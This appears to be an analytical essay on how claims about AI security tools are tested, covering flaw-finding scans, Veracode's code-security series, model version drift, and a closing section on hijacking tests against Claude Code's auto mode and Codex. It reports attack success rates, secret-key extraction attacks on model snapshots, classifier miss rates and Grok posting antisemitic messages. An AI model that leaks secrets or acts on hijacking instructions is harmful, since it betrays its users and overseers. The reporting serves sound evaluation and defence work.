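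A model that catches every flaw would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be real. Confirming a rate that low would require testing the model on around 3,800 sound functions, even if it raised no false alarms. A test with one repaired function can expose a serious problem but can't show that a model is ready to scan a large codebase.

A system around the model can improve these odds by discarding code that is unlikely to be flawed. If one function in 200 is flawed after this filtering, one alarm in about 134 is real at AISLE's false-alarm rate. Another approach is to rank functions by score and have people read only the top of the list. De Wachter and colleagues tried this on 75 known flaws. The model's ranking helped modestly, with their system placing the faulty function among the top 25 in its project in 16 cases, compared with about 11 if the same lists were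 shuffled.

### From one function to a whole kernel

AISLE responded to the false alarms by building such a system. In *System Over Model*, about a week after Anthropic's announcement, Fort released a scanner that anyone can download. It has one cheap model describe each file, look for flaws in it, and then review each suspected flaw several times. The model can search the rest of the code during these reviews.

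Fort ran each of six models three times on the flawed FreeBSD file and three times on the repaired one. This time the models had to find the flaw among 1,653 lines. They found it in 13 of 18 runs on the flawed file and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired file. Three of the six models had also been in the earlier test. Their detections fell from nine in nine runs to six in nine, and their false alarms fell from four in nine to one in nine. The scanner seems to trade some sensitivity for much better specificity, although nine runs per version are too few to measure the trade-off precisely. Fort also counted only false alarms about this flaw, and the models could have raised others on the same file.

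The scanner then went through the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the automatic reviews. Fort's team examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants and reported several to FreeBSD, where a maintainer confirmed one and prepared a fix. This is better evidence than the results on isolated functions, because nobody told the model where to look and the flaw was new. But Fort does not say how many of the 30 to 40 were real, or whether the flaw that Mythos found would have ranked among them before it was fixed. All this work and a similar scan of OpenBSD cost under $100 in model calls, not counting the reviewers' time.

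### Two misses, repeated

*System Over Model, Tested*, by the blogger clearbluejar, was the first detailed outside check of the scanner. Clearbluejar ran it on the part of the kernel that contains the FreeBSD flaw, about 50 files and 20,000 lines, using two open models that run on an ordinary graphics card. Both runs appeared to miss the flaw.

With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner produced 157 suspected flaws and passed 30 as valid. The target flaw was not among them because the model had described a safety check that did not exist in the code. With GPT-OSS-20b, the scanner flagged the right function, but the model called the flaw real in only one of three reviews, so the scanner marked it uncertain and dropped it.

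Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the file, so its earlier miss was one bad run in 18. GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14 repeats, though the 95% interval for its survival rate is wide, at 52% to 92%. Without these repeats, a reader might have concluded that the models weren't good enough, as clearbluejar nearly did.

Those rates apply to single steps or a single file, not to the whole scan. A flaw has to pass every step, so the full scan may miss it more often. The two original misses are weak evidence of this. If full scans failed only as often as the repeats suggest, both models would miss the flaw about once in 80 attempts (1/18 × 3/14), though clearbluejar may just have been unlucky. Repeating the full 50-file scan ten or twenty times would settle the question, and is feasible at about an hour per scan.

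A few runs can also mislead when the result looks decisive. In Vidoc Security's tests, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of its runs, and GPT-5.4 found it in none of its three. If the two models were equally good and three of the six runs succeeded, one model would still get all three successes by chance 10% of the time.

Repeated runs still produced mostly false alarms. clearbluejar checked all 30 findings from the Gemma run against the source code and judged only one to be a real defect. That defect could make the program lock itself up, but it was not the flaw the run was meant to find. The 21 findings from the other run were no better. This is a common problem with such tools. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) sampled 6,442 reports from AI-based and traditional scanners and found that a high share of the AI-based tools' reports were false.

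Repeating a test helps with mistakes that a model makes only sometimes. If a model finds a flaw in 79% of runs, and the runs are independent, at least one of three runs will find it 99% of the time. But every extra run adds false alarms unless the tester requires several runs to agree. Agreement won't remove an error that the model makes every time, as GPT-OSS-20b did with the repaired function in AISLE's test.

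It worked better to add a step in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This cut Gemma's list from 30 to five and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to four. To test whether the step would wrongly discard the famous flaw, clearbluejar submitted that flaw separately, and the step kept it all five times. But Gemma's original list of 30 had not included the flaw, so the step removed noise without recovering what Gemma had missed.

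### What it means to reproduce a result

Calling a result "reproduced" can mean that someone got the same numbers from the original data and code, ran the same method again and got a similar result, or tested the same claim in another way. The follow-ups to AISLE's tests differed in which of these they did.

AISLE published its transcripts, so anyone can regrade the original answers, but none of the follow-ups described here regraded the whole set. A LessWrong commenter came closest by adding up the published results and pointing out the 12 false alarms in 18.

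Using AISLE's own scanner and one of the same models, clearbluejar repeated the method on a larger body of code. The result partly held up. The small models could find the flaw, but a single run was unreliable and the useful findings were hard to pick out. Fort also ran three repeats on the flawed function. Brower ran the same kind of test on the repaired code, which showed that the original design had no control.

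Semgrep, Vidoc Security, and David and Gervais tested the claim in other ways, and their results conflict. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs but in none of Semgrep's eight whole-file runs. Vidoc's agents examined the file in chunks and could look up other code, while Semgrep used a simple prompt, and the two companies graded the answers differently. Neither result refutes the other. They suggest that the claim "small or public models can find these flaws" is too vague to confirm or reject without details of the amount of code, the tools, the number of runs and the tolerance for false alarms.

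AISLE's prompts may have caused some of its 12 false alarms. Fort himself suspected that the prompts had nudged the models towards finding flaws. In a further test, clearbluejar gave five local set-ups the flawed and repaired functions without hints, and four told the two apart. One of the four used GPT-OSS-20b, which had failed all three of AISLE's trials on the repaired code. The fifth, Gemma 4 31B, raised a false alarm at first but cleared the repaired function in six repeats.

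Most of these corrections were possible only because AISLE had been unusually open. Semgrep could point to the hints because the prompts were public, and clearbluejar could run the scanner because its code was public too. The blogger then published the code and results of the new runs. Outsiders could check and correct far less of Anthropic's larger evaluation. Few had access to Mythos, and Anthropic withheld details of the flaws it had found, with good reason, since more than 99% of them were still unrepaired.

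### Does the system matter more than the model?

Fort thought his argument still held despite the false alarms. In his view, they showed that the system around a model matters more than the model, because the system has to catch such errors. One critic on LessWrong objected that AISLE had said other components could catch them but hadn't demonstrated it. The scanner and clearbluejar's extra step were both partial answers to this objection.

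Both show that a better system helps, but not that it matters more than a better model. To compare the two effects, a tester would have to run several models in the same system and each model in several systems. AISLE ran several models in the same system, for three flaws. On the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos had found, detection ranged from one of three runs for Qwen3 32B to all three for GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-5.4. This suggests that the choice of model matters too, although three runs per model are too few to establish it. AISLE had no access to Mythos, so it couldn't include that model in the comparison.

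De Wachter and colleagues come closest to showing what a good system can do with a weak model. Their search of more than 4,000 projects used a small model to rank candidates and led to 187 confirmed memory-safety flaws. But stronger models and people checked the candidates, and the researchers describe the idea that the system matters more than the model's size as an untested interpretation.

In June 2026 the research organization Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which separates finding flaws from building working attacks on them. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. AISLE's tests provide little evidence about this skill because Fort asked models to reason about attacks but never had them build any. He acknowledged that Mythos might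 have a real lead there.

Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos's advantage in finding flaws. Organizations with access to Mythos reported far more serious vulnerabilities in April and May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so more spending could explain much of the rise. The review cites AISLE's claim as some evidence that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. It also cites Mythos's results on curl, a heavily checked program, where the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in this area is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. If so, the advantage is mainly in specificity, which AISLE's first FreeBSD and OpenBSD tests could not measure.

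Some press coverage was more definite than the evidence justified. The Decoder's article reported the false alarms on repaired code and GPT-5.4's failure on the OpenBSD flaw, but its headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, mentioned neither.

On 17 June AISLE answered its critics with a count of publicly credited vulnerabilities. In one FreeBSD release cycle, AISLE and Anthropic were each credited with three. The count supports AISLE's claim that its whole system finds real flaws in important software. It doesn't support the claim about small models, because AISLE uses many models, including Anthropic's, and because the count depends on where each company looked and how much it spent. But for a company that wants to buy AISLE's service, the whole system's record is more relevant than a small model's performance on one function.

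## Three models, 121 suspected flaws and one in common

AISLE's first tests of small models lacked sound code as a control. A November 2026 study by Echo, a company that sells software hardened against attack, also lacked a control. Echo had three models search the same open-source projects for flaws and found that their lists barely overlapped. But it ran each model only once per project, so nobody knows how much two lists from the same model would have overlapped.

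The models were Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol (which Echo used through OpenAI's programme for vetted security teams) and the open-weight GLM-5.3. According to Echo's press release, which IT Business Net published as *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), the models first raised 446 potential findings, and 121 distinct ones remained after filtering. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

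Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, described the set-up to Smith (2026) for *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*. The models scanned two libraries from Maven, a repository of mostly Java code, and one package from npm, the main repository for JavaScript. Echo chose popular libraries that read data from untrusted sources, because attackers favour such code. All three models used the same scaffold.

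### How Echo checked the findings

Echo cut the list from 446 to 121 by removing repeated reports, unreachable problems, documented behaviour and false positives, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*. It then used automated tests to try to build a working attack for each of the 55 findings that the models had rated High or Critical. Of these, 31 were confirmed at high severity, 11 worked but did less damage than the model had claimed, and 13 did not work. The other 66 findings, which had lower ratings, were not tested this way. The 121 are therefore suspected flaws, and some are probably not flaws.

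The press release makes the models look worse at judging severity than they were. It says that 45% of the findings were rated High or Critical and that 26% held up at that level. The 26% is 31 of all 121 findings, including those that no model had called severe, but readers could take it as a share of the findings rated High or Critical. Saggie told Smith that the fairer measure was 31 of the 55 findings with those ratings, or 56%. Counting attacks that did less damage, 42 of the 55 worked in some form.

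GLM-5.3 wrote the test attacks for all three models' findings, although Echo considered it the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit. A working attack is good evidence of a flaw whoever wrote it, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that there is no flaw, because GLM-5.3 may have been unable to exploit a real one. It may also have been better at exploiting flaws it had found itself, which would favour it in any comparison.

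The confirmations that Echo reports come from these tests, not from the projects' maintainers. Echo has not named the projects because it is still disclosing the flaws, so outsiders can't check the list either. Outsiders did check some of the results of Anthropic's search with the earlier Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports, using figures compiled by Echo, that outside firms reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 candidates and judged 90.8% of those real, and that maintainers acknowledged 1,451 of the 1,596 reports they received.

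Agreement between models did not guarantee a real flaw. All three models raised eight of the same issues, but filtering removed seven of them. Snyk (2026), a company that sells a code scanner, found another example in its VulnBench JS 1.0 benchmark. One test program built a database query unsafely but passed it to a function that only printed it, so there was no database to attack. Claude models still reported a database flaw in all 25 runs. These results are a reason for caution about the suggestion in *AI Experiment Notes*, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, that companies start with the problems several models report.

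### The argument for several models

Saggie called the search for the best model "the wrong question". Echo thinks a company that scans its code with one model could miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another. This implies that buyers should run several models, and Echo sells a product, Echo Frontier, that does this.

The small overlap supports the argument only if most of the 121 findings are real and Echo matched them correctly. False alarms that differ from model to model would also make the lists differ. In the Japanese institute's own comparison of three models on one program, one model apparently reported more problems partly because it listed similar ones separately for each place they occurred. If Echo counted two descriptions of the same flaw as two findings, the true overlap was larger.

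Most importantly, the case for using several models depends on the lists differing because of the models rather than ordinary variation between scans. Otherwise, a buyer could get the same benefit by running one model again. Echo ran each model once, so its comparison can't separate these explanations. The Japanese institute also ran each model once, but it said so and warned that results can change between attempts with the same model.

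### Three scans by one model

A simple calculation shows how easily chance could produce Echo's pattern. Suppose that the code contains 313 flaws, and that each scan by a single model has an independent 15% chance of finding any given one. Three scans would then be expected to produce:

- found once: 313 × 3 × 0.15 × 0.85² ≈ 102
- found twice: 313 × 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 ≈ 18
- found three times: 313 × 0.15³ ≈ 1

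That almost exactly matches Echo's 100, 20 and 1, even though the calculation assumes no difference between models. The remaining 192 flaws would go unnoticed. Because 313 and 15% were chosen to fit, the match isn't evidence that the projects contain 313 flaws or that scans behave this way. But it does mean Echo's pattern by itself can't show that the models differ in which flaws they tend to find.

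The assumption that all flaws are equally hard to find matters because in practice some are easier than others, and repeated scans by one model will tend to find the easy ones again. The table keeps the 313 flaws and the average chance of 15%, but changes how that chance is spread among them.

| Three scans by one model | Found once | Found twice | Found three times | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
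| Every flaw has a 15% chance | 102 | 18 | 1 | 121 |
| Half have a 30% chance, half have none | 69 | 30 | 4 | 103 |
| The model always finds 47 and never the rest | 0 | 0 | 47 | 47 |

In every row, one scan finds 47 flaws on average. In the first row, two more scans by the same model add as many new flaws as scans by two other models did in Echo's study. In the last row they add none, so the buyer needs a different model to find more. Echo's figures don't show which row is closest to the truth.

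The warning about attackers doesn't depend on the two sides using different models either. In the first row, if an attacker and a defender each scan the code once with the same model, the defender will miss 85% of what the attacker finds.

### What repeated scans have shown

Snyk's benchmark includes the kind of control that Echo's study lacks, though it used different code and models. Snyk ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript programs. It divided their findings into those that matched its own scanner's results and those that didn't. Of the 158 matching findings, 134 appeared in all five runs. The other 161 were much less stable, with 80 appearing in only one run and 22 in all five.

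Even these unstable findings overlapped more than Echo's. Snyk's counts imply that across any three of the five runs, an average of about 55% of the extra findings would appear once, 22% twice and 23% in all three. Echo's shares were 83%, 17% and 1%. If repeated scans of Echo's projects by one model overlapped as much as Snyk's did, differences between the models would explain much of Echo's result.

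However, Snyk's largest program had fewer than 400 lines of code, so a model could read everything on every run, whereas one of Echo's libraries had more than 80,000 lines. In a project that size, a model may examine different parts of the code on each run. Snyk's two groups also had different matching rules. A finding counted as a match if it named the right type of flaw, even in the wrong place, but an extra finding had to recur on the same line to count as the same one. This difference probably exaggerates the contrast in stability between the two groups.

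Experience with other code suggests that repeat scans can differ a great deal. The network company Cloudflare found that a single run of its own scanning tool caught only about half the bugs that several runs did. Echo's models found an average of 48 of the 121 suspected flaws each, or 39%, which isn't much lower than half. DZone describes three runs of one prompt on one application that produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, and the longer lists didn't simply add to the shorter ones. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, from the security company Tenable, reports that this earlier Mythos model also gave different outputs for identical inputs.

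There is also some direct evidence that models differ. In Semgrep's test on the file containing the old OpenBSD flaw, Qwen 3.6-plus named the right function in all eight runs, though only once as its main finding, and none of the other four models came close. A difference that persists over eight runs is unlikely to be luck. But this one concerns a single flaw, and Vidoc Security got good results on it from Opus 4.6 with a different scaffold, so the difference may not be a fixed property of the models.

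 The models probably do differ in what they find, but only repeated scans of the same projects could show by how much.

### Eleven models on four datasets

A journal study published the same year also found no overall winner. Kouliaridis and colleagues, from the University of the Aegean and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared 11 models on four public datasets covering Android apps, software for connected devices, and smart contracts. Several models did well in particular areas, but none was best on all four datasets, according to The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026).

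Public datasets come with known answers, so a tester can measure what share of the flaws each model finds. Echo couldn't do this because nobody knows how many flaws its three projects contain. But a model's score on a dataset doesn't show whether it finds the same flaws as other models. Two models that each find half of the flaws could find the same ones or completely different ones.

The lack of an overall winner also does little to show that the models have different strengths, because chance alone would usually produce it. If luck decided the order of 11 equally good models on each dataset, the same model would lead on all four only once in 1,331 tries (11³). Echo likewise stressed that no model led on all three of its projects, but three equally good models would produce that result eight times in nine. To show different strengths, a tester needs gaps between models on each kind of code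 that are larger than the variation between runs.

The two studies also lead to different advice. Kouliaridis and colleagues recommend choosing a model to suit the type of software, which could still mean running only one. Echo recommends running several models on the same software.

### What one scan misses

Echo's study does support the more modest conclusion that a single scan misses a lot. For example, only Mythos found a flaw in the npm package that lets an attacker crash a service with 512 bytes of bad input. Saggie told Smith that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol looked at it but was checking for a different kind of attack. Either model might have behaved differently on a second run.

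Models also miss many flaws in tests where the flaws are already known. In *Security Benchmark*, Sinanan-Singh (2026) reports that the best of 21 models missed nearly four in ten of 141 human-verified flaws. In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, GLM-5.3 and two versions of Grok 4.6 found 13% to 17% of the flaws, so the 15% in the worked example is realistic for some models. For most models in that test, about 70% to 90% of the findings were real, so a short list of mostly correct findings can still miss most of the flaws.

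More scans help, even when they come from the same model. The security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws, and PentesterLab (2026) reports that combining each model's three runs substantially improved coverage for most of the models.

Price therefore matters when choosing between scanning with another model and scanning again with the same one. Echo's scans cost about $22 with GLM-5.3, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 with Mythos. Echo pointed out that GLM-5.3 found confirmed flaws that Mythos had missed, but a second Mythos scan might have found some of them too. For the price of one Mythos scan, a company could run GPT-5.6 Sol ten times or GLM-5.3 thirteen times.

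For about $710, plus the work of checking the results, Echo could have run all three models twice more on every project and compared the overlap between scans by one model with the overlap between models. A company could start with just two more GLM-5.3 scans, which would cost about $44 for Echo's projects. If they mostly repeated the suspected flaws from the first scan, that would be a good reason to pay for a different model.

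## One code-security test repeated on successive model versions

Echo compared three models at a single point in time. Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has given new models the same kind of test since July 2025, so readers can follow its results over time. It is hard to tell, though, whether better results come from improvements in the models, a change in which models Veracode tested, or chance.

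Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) describes the method. In each task, the model fills in missing code in a single Java, JavaScript, C# or Python function, following a comment that describes what the code should do. There is always a secure and an insecure way to do this, and the prompt doesn't mention security.

One task asks for a database query that fetches a user's record. If the model's code inserts the user's input directly into the query, an attacker can add their own commands, a flaw called SQL injection. A prepared statement prevents this by keeping the input separate from the command. The other three flaws are cross-site scripting (a web page runs untrusted text as code), log injection (untrusted text gets into a log file, where it can forge entries) and weak cryptography. The test has five tasks for each combination of four languages and four flaws,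 or 80 in total.

Veracode compiles the code and scans whatever compiles with its own static analysis tool, which looks for flaws without running the program. The security pass rate is the share of tasks for which the model chose the secure option. Veracode doesn't check whether the rest of the code works, so a model could pass by leaving out the query. Veracode reviewed a small sample by hand and found this extremely rare. It doesn't state how many times it ran each task or at what temperature.

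### Five rounds

| Round | Models | Average pass rate | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Over 100 | 55% | Not given |
| October 2025 | 20 | 57% | GPT-5 Mini, 72% |
| Spring 2026 | Latest flagship models | 55% | Not given |
| July 2026 | 11 | 56% | GPT-5.5, 68% |
| October 2026 | 18 | 62% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, 73% |

The 57% is the mean of the 20 scores that Veracode listed. In July 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 62% (Underhill, *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, 2026). The next table gives the average pass rate for each type of flaw in the four rounds that have exact figures, including those in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026).

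| Flaw | July 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% | 12% | 13% |

The languages and types of flaw stayed the same throughout, and the test never included security instructions. The 80 tasks also stayed the same until at least July 2026, but the blogger Vonk (2026) notes in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that Veracode's October announcement doesn't give the number of tasks. The choice of models changed most.

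### What the averages cover

Veracode (2026) called the rise to 62% the first meaningful gain since 2025. Vonk found that the 18 models' scores do average 62%, but the rates for the four types of flaw average only 50%, and those for the four languages 53%. With the same number of tasks for each type, these averages should match. Rounding can't explain the gap. Even if all 18 models had passed every task on SQL injection and cryptography, they would have needed to pass 24% of the remaining tasks to average 62%, and the published rates for the other two types are 18% and 13%.

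The mismatch goes back to the first round, when the four types averaged 48% and the headline was 55%. It also appears in Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), which announced the July 2026 round. Coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, yet the average for all models was 56%. The breakdowns may cover a different set of models from the headline. If they include every model tested since the series began, their averages would barely move between rounds, even if the newest models were much better.

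July's 56% may be a running average, since Veracode describes it as covering four rounds and more than 100 models. This probably makes little difference, because the published scores imply that July's 11 models averaged between 54% and 57%, so October's 18 did about five to eight points better. But as Vonk points out, a better average for a different group of models doesn't show that any particular model improved. October's group may have included stronger models.

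Veracode also misstated the previous record. Its October announcement said 73% broke a "previous high of 68%", but GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% a year earlier. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), a summary of the July results, mentions that score. On 80 tasks, 58 passes make 72.5%, so the 72% and 73% may well be the same result rounded differently.

### One product name, different behaviour

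Veracode mostly compares models with different names. Version drift is harder to notice because the product's behaviour changes while its name stays the same. A company could approve a model after a good test result and later be using a different version without having changed anything.

Test results can drift when a new snapshot replaces an old one under the same model name. In *Chasing Shadows*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Evertz, Risse and colleagues gave models a secret key to keep confidential, then made about 1,000 attempts to extract it from each snapshot. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time against the January 2024 one. Evertz and colleagues also call the differences within other products notable, but some are small enough to be due to chance, such as the range of 1.8% to 2.3%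 across three snapshots of GPT-4 Turbo.

Drift of this kind first drew wide attention in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. The code itself had not necessarily become worse, so a large drop in a score can also come from how a test processes answers.

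A provider can also change the system prompt or safety filters around a model. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, and xAI blamed a change in the software and instructions around the model, not the model itself. Similarly, if DeepSeek switched off the risk control system around R1, the product would become less safe without any change to the model.

The security of an open-weight model also depends on which version the host runs. Many hosts use quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. Evertz and colleagues made the same secret-key attacks on CodeLlama 7B, an older coding model from Meta. The attacks succeeded 18% of the time against the uncompressed model and 70% against a 2-bit version from the distributor Ollama. They succeeded 15% of the time against Ollama's 4-bit version, but 58% against a 4-bit version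 from another distributor, TheBloke. A buyer therefore can't rely on a description like "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit", which leaves out the distributor. Compression doesn't always make a model more vulnerable, though. The attacks succeeded less often against the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B (10%) than against the uncompressed one (21%).

Finally, a product can send a request to a different model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. In Veracode (2025), GPT-5 passed 70% of the tasks, while the non-reasoning GPT-5-chat passed 52%. If the gap holds for everyday coding requests, the security of the code a user gets could depend heavily on the router.

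### Peer-reviewed papers that leave out the version

Peer-reviewed papers, like blog posts, often fail to identify the model they used. Evertz and colleagues checked 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security, published in 2023 and 2024 at eight leading security and software engineering conferences. Two reviewers read each paper. They found that 53 papers gave too little detail to identify the exact model, and another nine gave too little for part of their work. None of these 62 papers discussed the problem.

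Anyone who wants to repeat such a study has to guess which model it used. Evertz and colleagues tested candidate models for a published hate-speech detection method whose paper had named only "GPT-4". The method caught 82% of the hateful posts with one candidate, 41% with GPT-4 Turbo and 62% with GPT-4.1. OpenAI sells the last two as separate products, so part of this spread comes from the paper's imprecise model name rather than from drift.

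*Chasing Shadows* passed peer review too, but it appears to contain an error in its numbers. Evertz and colleagues report 1,000 attempts for every version of every model, but most of the percentages for TheBloke's versions exactly match results from 98 attempts. For example, the 58.16% for the 4-bit CodeLlama is 57 out of 98. Even with 98 attempts, the gap between the two 4-bit versions is far too large to be chance.

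### Telling drift from noise

To find out whether a new version behaves differently, a tester has to run the same set of tasks on the old and new versions under the same conditions. The tester can then compare the results task by task, as with the pairs in the DeepSeek R1 case. Running the old version twice helps show how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

Suppose a company has 80 tasks and the old version passes 44 (55%). The table shows a repeat run of the old version and three possible results for the new one. The last column gives the probability of a split at least this uneven between newly passed and newly failed tasks if each changed result were a coin toss.

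| Second run | Newly passed | Newly failed | Total passed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version again | 3 | 3 | 44 | 100% |
| New version, result A | 9 | 1 | 52 | 2% |
| New version, result B | 20 | 12 | 52 | 22% |
| New version, result C | 12 | 12 | 44 | 100% |

In both result A and result B, the pass rate rises from 55% to 65%. The totals alone give a 95% interval for the change of about −5 to +25 percentage points, which is too wide to conclude much. The task-by-task results in A are good evidence of an improvement, because nine of the ten tasks that changed went from failing to passing. Those in B are not, but 32 tasks changed, compared with six when the old version was run twice, so the new version almost certainly behaves differently. It is unclear whether it is safer.

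Result C would be easy to miss because the pass rate is the same as before, even though the results changed on 24 tasks. If the 12 new failures were all in Java, a company that writes Java would have a serious problem that the overall pass rate doesn't show.

By the same reasoning, a test of 80 tasks, each run once, cannot show a statistically significant gain of less than 7.5 points. Even if every task whose result changes goes from fail to pass, at least six must change for the p-value to fall below the usual 5% threshold (2 × (1/2)^6 = 3%). The rise from 68% to 73% between Veracode's top-scoring models in July and October is about four tasks. If each model ran all 80 tasks once, that rise would not be significant even if Veracode published every result.

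Larger changes are easier to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% in October 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73% a year later, which would be 39 and 58 passes. If the models were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance at most about 2% of the time, no matter how many tasks both passed. Opus 5.5 seems to write more secure code than Opus 4.1 on tasks like these.

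Veracode staff have rightly called a gap between 51% and 52% "essentially noise", but the company hasn't always applied this to its own results. In October 2025 it reported "a small dip" for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored three points below its predecessor, and Opus 4.1, which scored one point below. Those gaps amount to two or three tasks for Sonnet and one for Opus. In spring 2026 Veracode described OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 5.2 as within the margin of error of GPT-4.1, but didn't say how large the margin was.

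The scanner can change too, because its maker updates it. If a newer scanner recognizes more flaws, an unchanged model will get a lower score. A tester can easily rule this out by saving the code from earlier tests and scanning it again with the current scanner. The saved code is even more useful once the developer has retired the old model, because nobody can rerun that model. Evertz and colleagues recommend recording the model's exact version, how and when the tester accessed it, and, for an open model, its level of compression.

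If a fixed set of tasks gets into a model's training data, the model's score can rise without its code becoming any safer. When Evertz and colleagues deliberately trained a small flaw-detecting model on a fifth of its test data, its F1 score, which combines missed flaws and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, rose by 0.08 to 0.11. But they found no sign that seven other models had memorized a well-known public collection of flaws. Testers can limit this risk by keeping the tasks private and adding a few new ones each round, with separate scores for the old and new sets.

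### How long a result stays useful

A pass rate applies to one version and can become misleading within months. In October 2025, no Claude model on Veracode's list scored above 53%. A company that ruled out Claude because of those scores and never checked again would have excluded one of the two leaders a year later.

Newer versions aren't always better. GPT-5 scored 70% in October 2025, but Veracode found its successors, GPT-5.1 and 5.2, roughly equal to GPT-4.1, which had scored 59%. A company that upgraded from GPT-5 may have ended up with less secure code, though Veracode may have tested the newer models with less reasoning than GPT-5.

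A lesson about a type of weakness can last longer, especially if there is a good explanation for it. A prepared statement is always a safe choice for a database query, so a model can learn to use one by habit. To prevent log injection, the model has to know which data came from outside. Veracode acknowledges that its tasks don't include this information, because the model sees only one function. Part of the low score on log injection therefore comes from the design of the test. An AI agent that can read the whole project might do better, but Veracode tested models without such tools.

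The practical advice for reviewers is to follow data from outside to every place the program uses it, whichever model wrote the code. Vonk did this for a sign-up form on his own website and found that the visitor's address never reached the log.

But the low averages for cross-site scripting and log injection probably understate how well the best models do. Those two flaws account for 40 of the 80 tasks. If all tasks count equally, a model with 58 passes must have passed at least 18 of these 40, even if it passed all the others. That is 45%, about three times the published average. The same applies to GPT-5 Mini in October 2025. Veracode reported no improvement on these flaws at the time, and thought it unlikely that language models would ever trace data in this way directly.

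The leading models could pass without tracing data through the program, by cleaning every input as a precaution. They need to see only a single function to do this. According to Vonk, Veracode's co-founder Chris Wysopal also doubts that the progress on cross-site scripting proves that models can trace data. Tasks in which some inputs need cleaning and others must stay unchanged would help to show whether models are tracing data or cleaning everything.

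## A commissioned test that found no failures

When a test finds no failures, readers have only the number of attempts to judge it by, whereas Veracode's test gave them many failures to compare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that none of 720 hijacking attempts against the company's coding agent succeeded.

With manual approval, Claude Code asks the user before it takes risky actions, but users approve 97% of these requests, many probably without reading them. In auto mode, a classifier model decides instead, and it blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026. Separate probes scan the material the agent reads for hidden instructions.

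### How the test worked

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 hijacking scenarios ten times each. An attack succeeded if the agent did something that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios, so it couldn't tune its safeguards to them. The attacks were optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and were new to every model in the results. For comparison, Trajectory Labs also tested OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

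| Agent and model | Mode | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Claude Code with the same models | No added safeguards | 2 of 2,160 in total | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The counts other than zero follow from the published percentages, assuming that "latest models" in Anthropic's post means the same three models throughout.

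The Codex results show that the attacks could work, so useless attacks don't explain why none succeeded with auto mode on. But this result is very weak evidence that auto mode itself helps, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If auto mode made no difference, there would still be a one in four chance that both successes fell in the runs without it.

Most attacks in the hijacking test failed before the classifier had anything to block, so the zero also isn't the classifier's error rate. In another study in the same post, the classifier missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands (11%), while paid human testers missed 86%. Apollo Research, a safety company, tried synthetic attacks on the classifier and found a 7% miss rate after Anthropic had made improvements.

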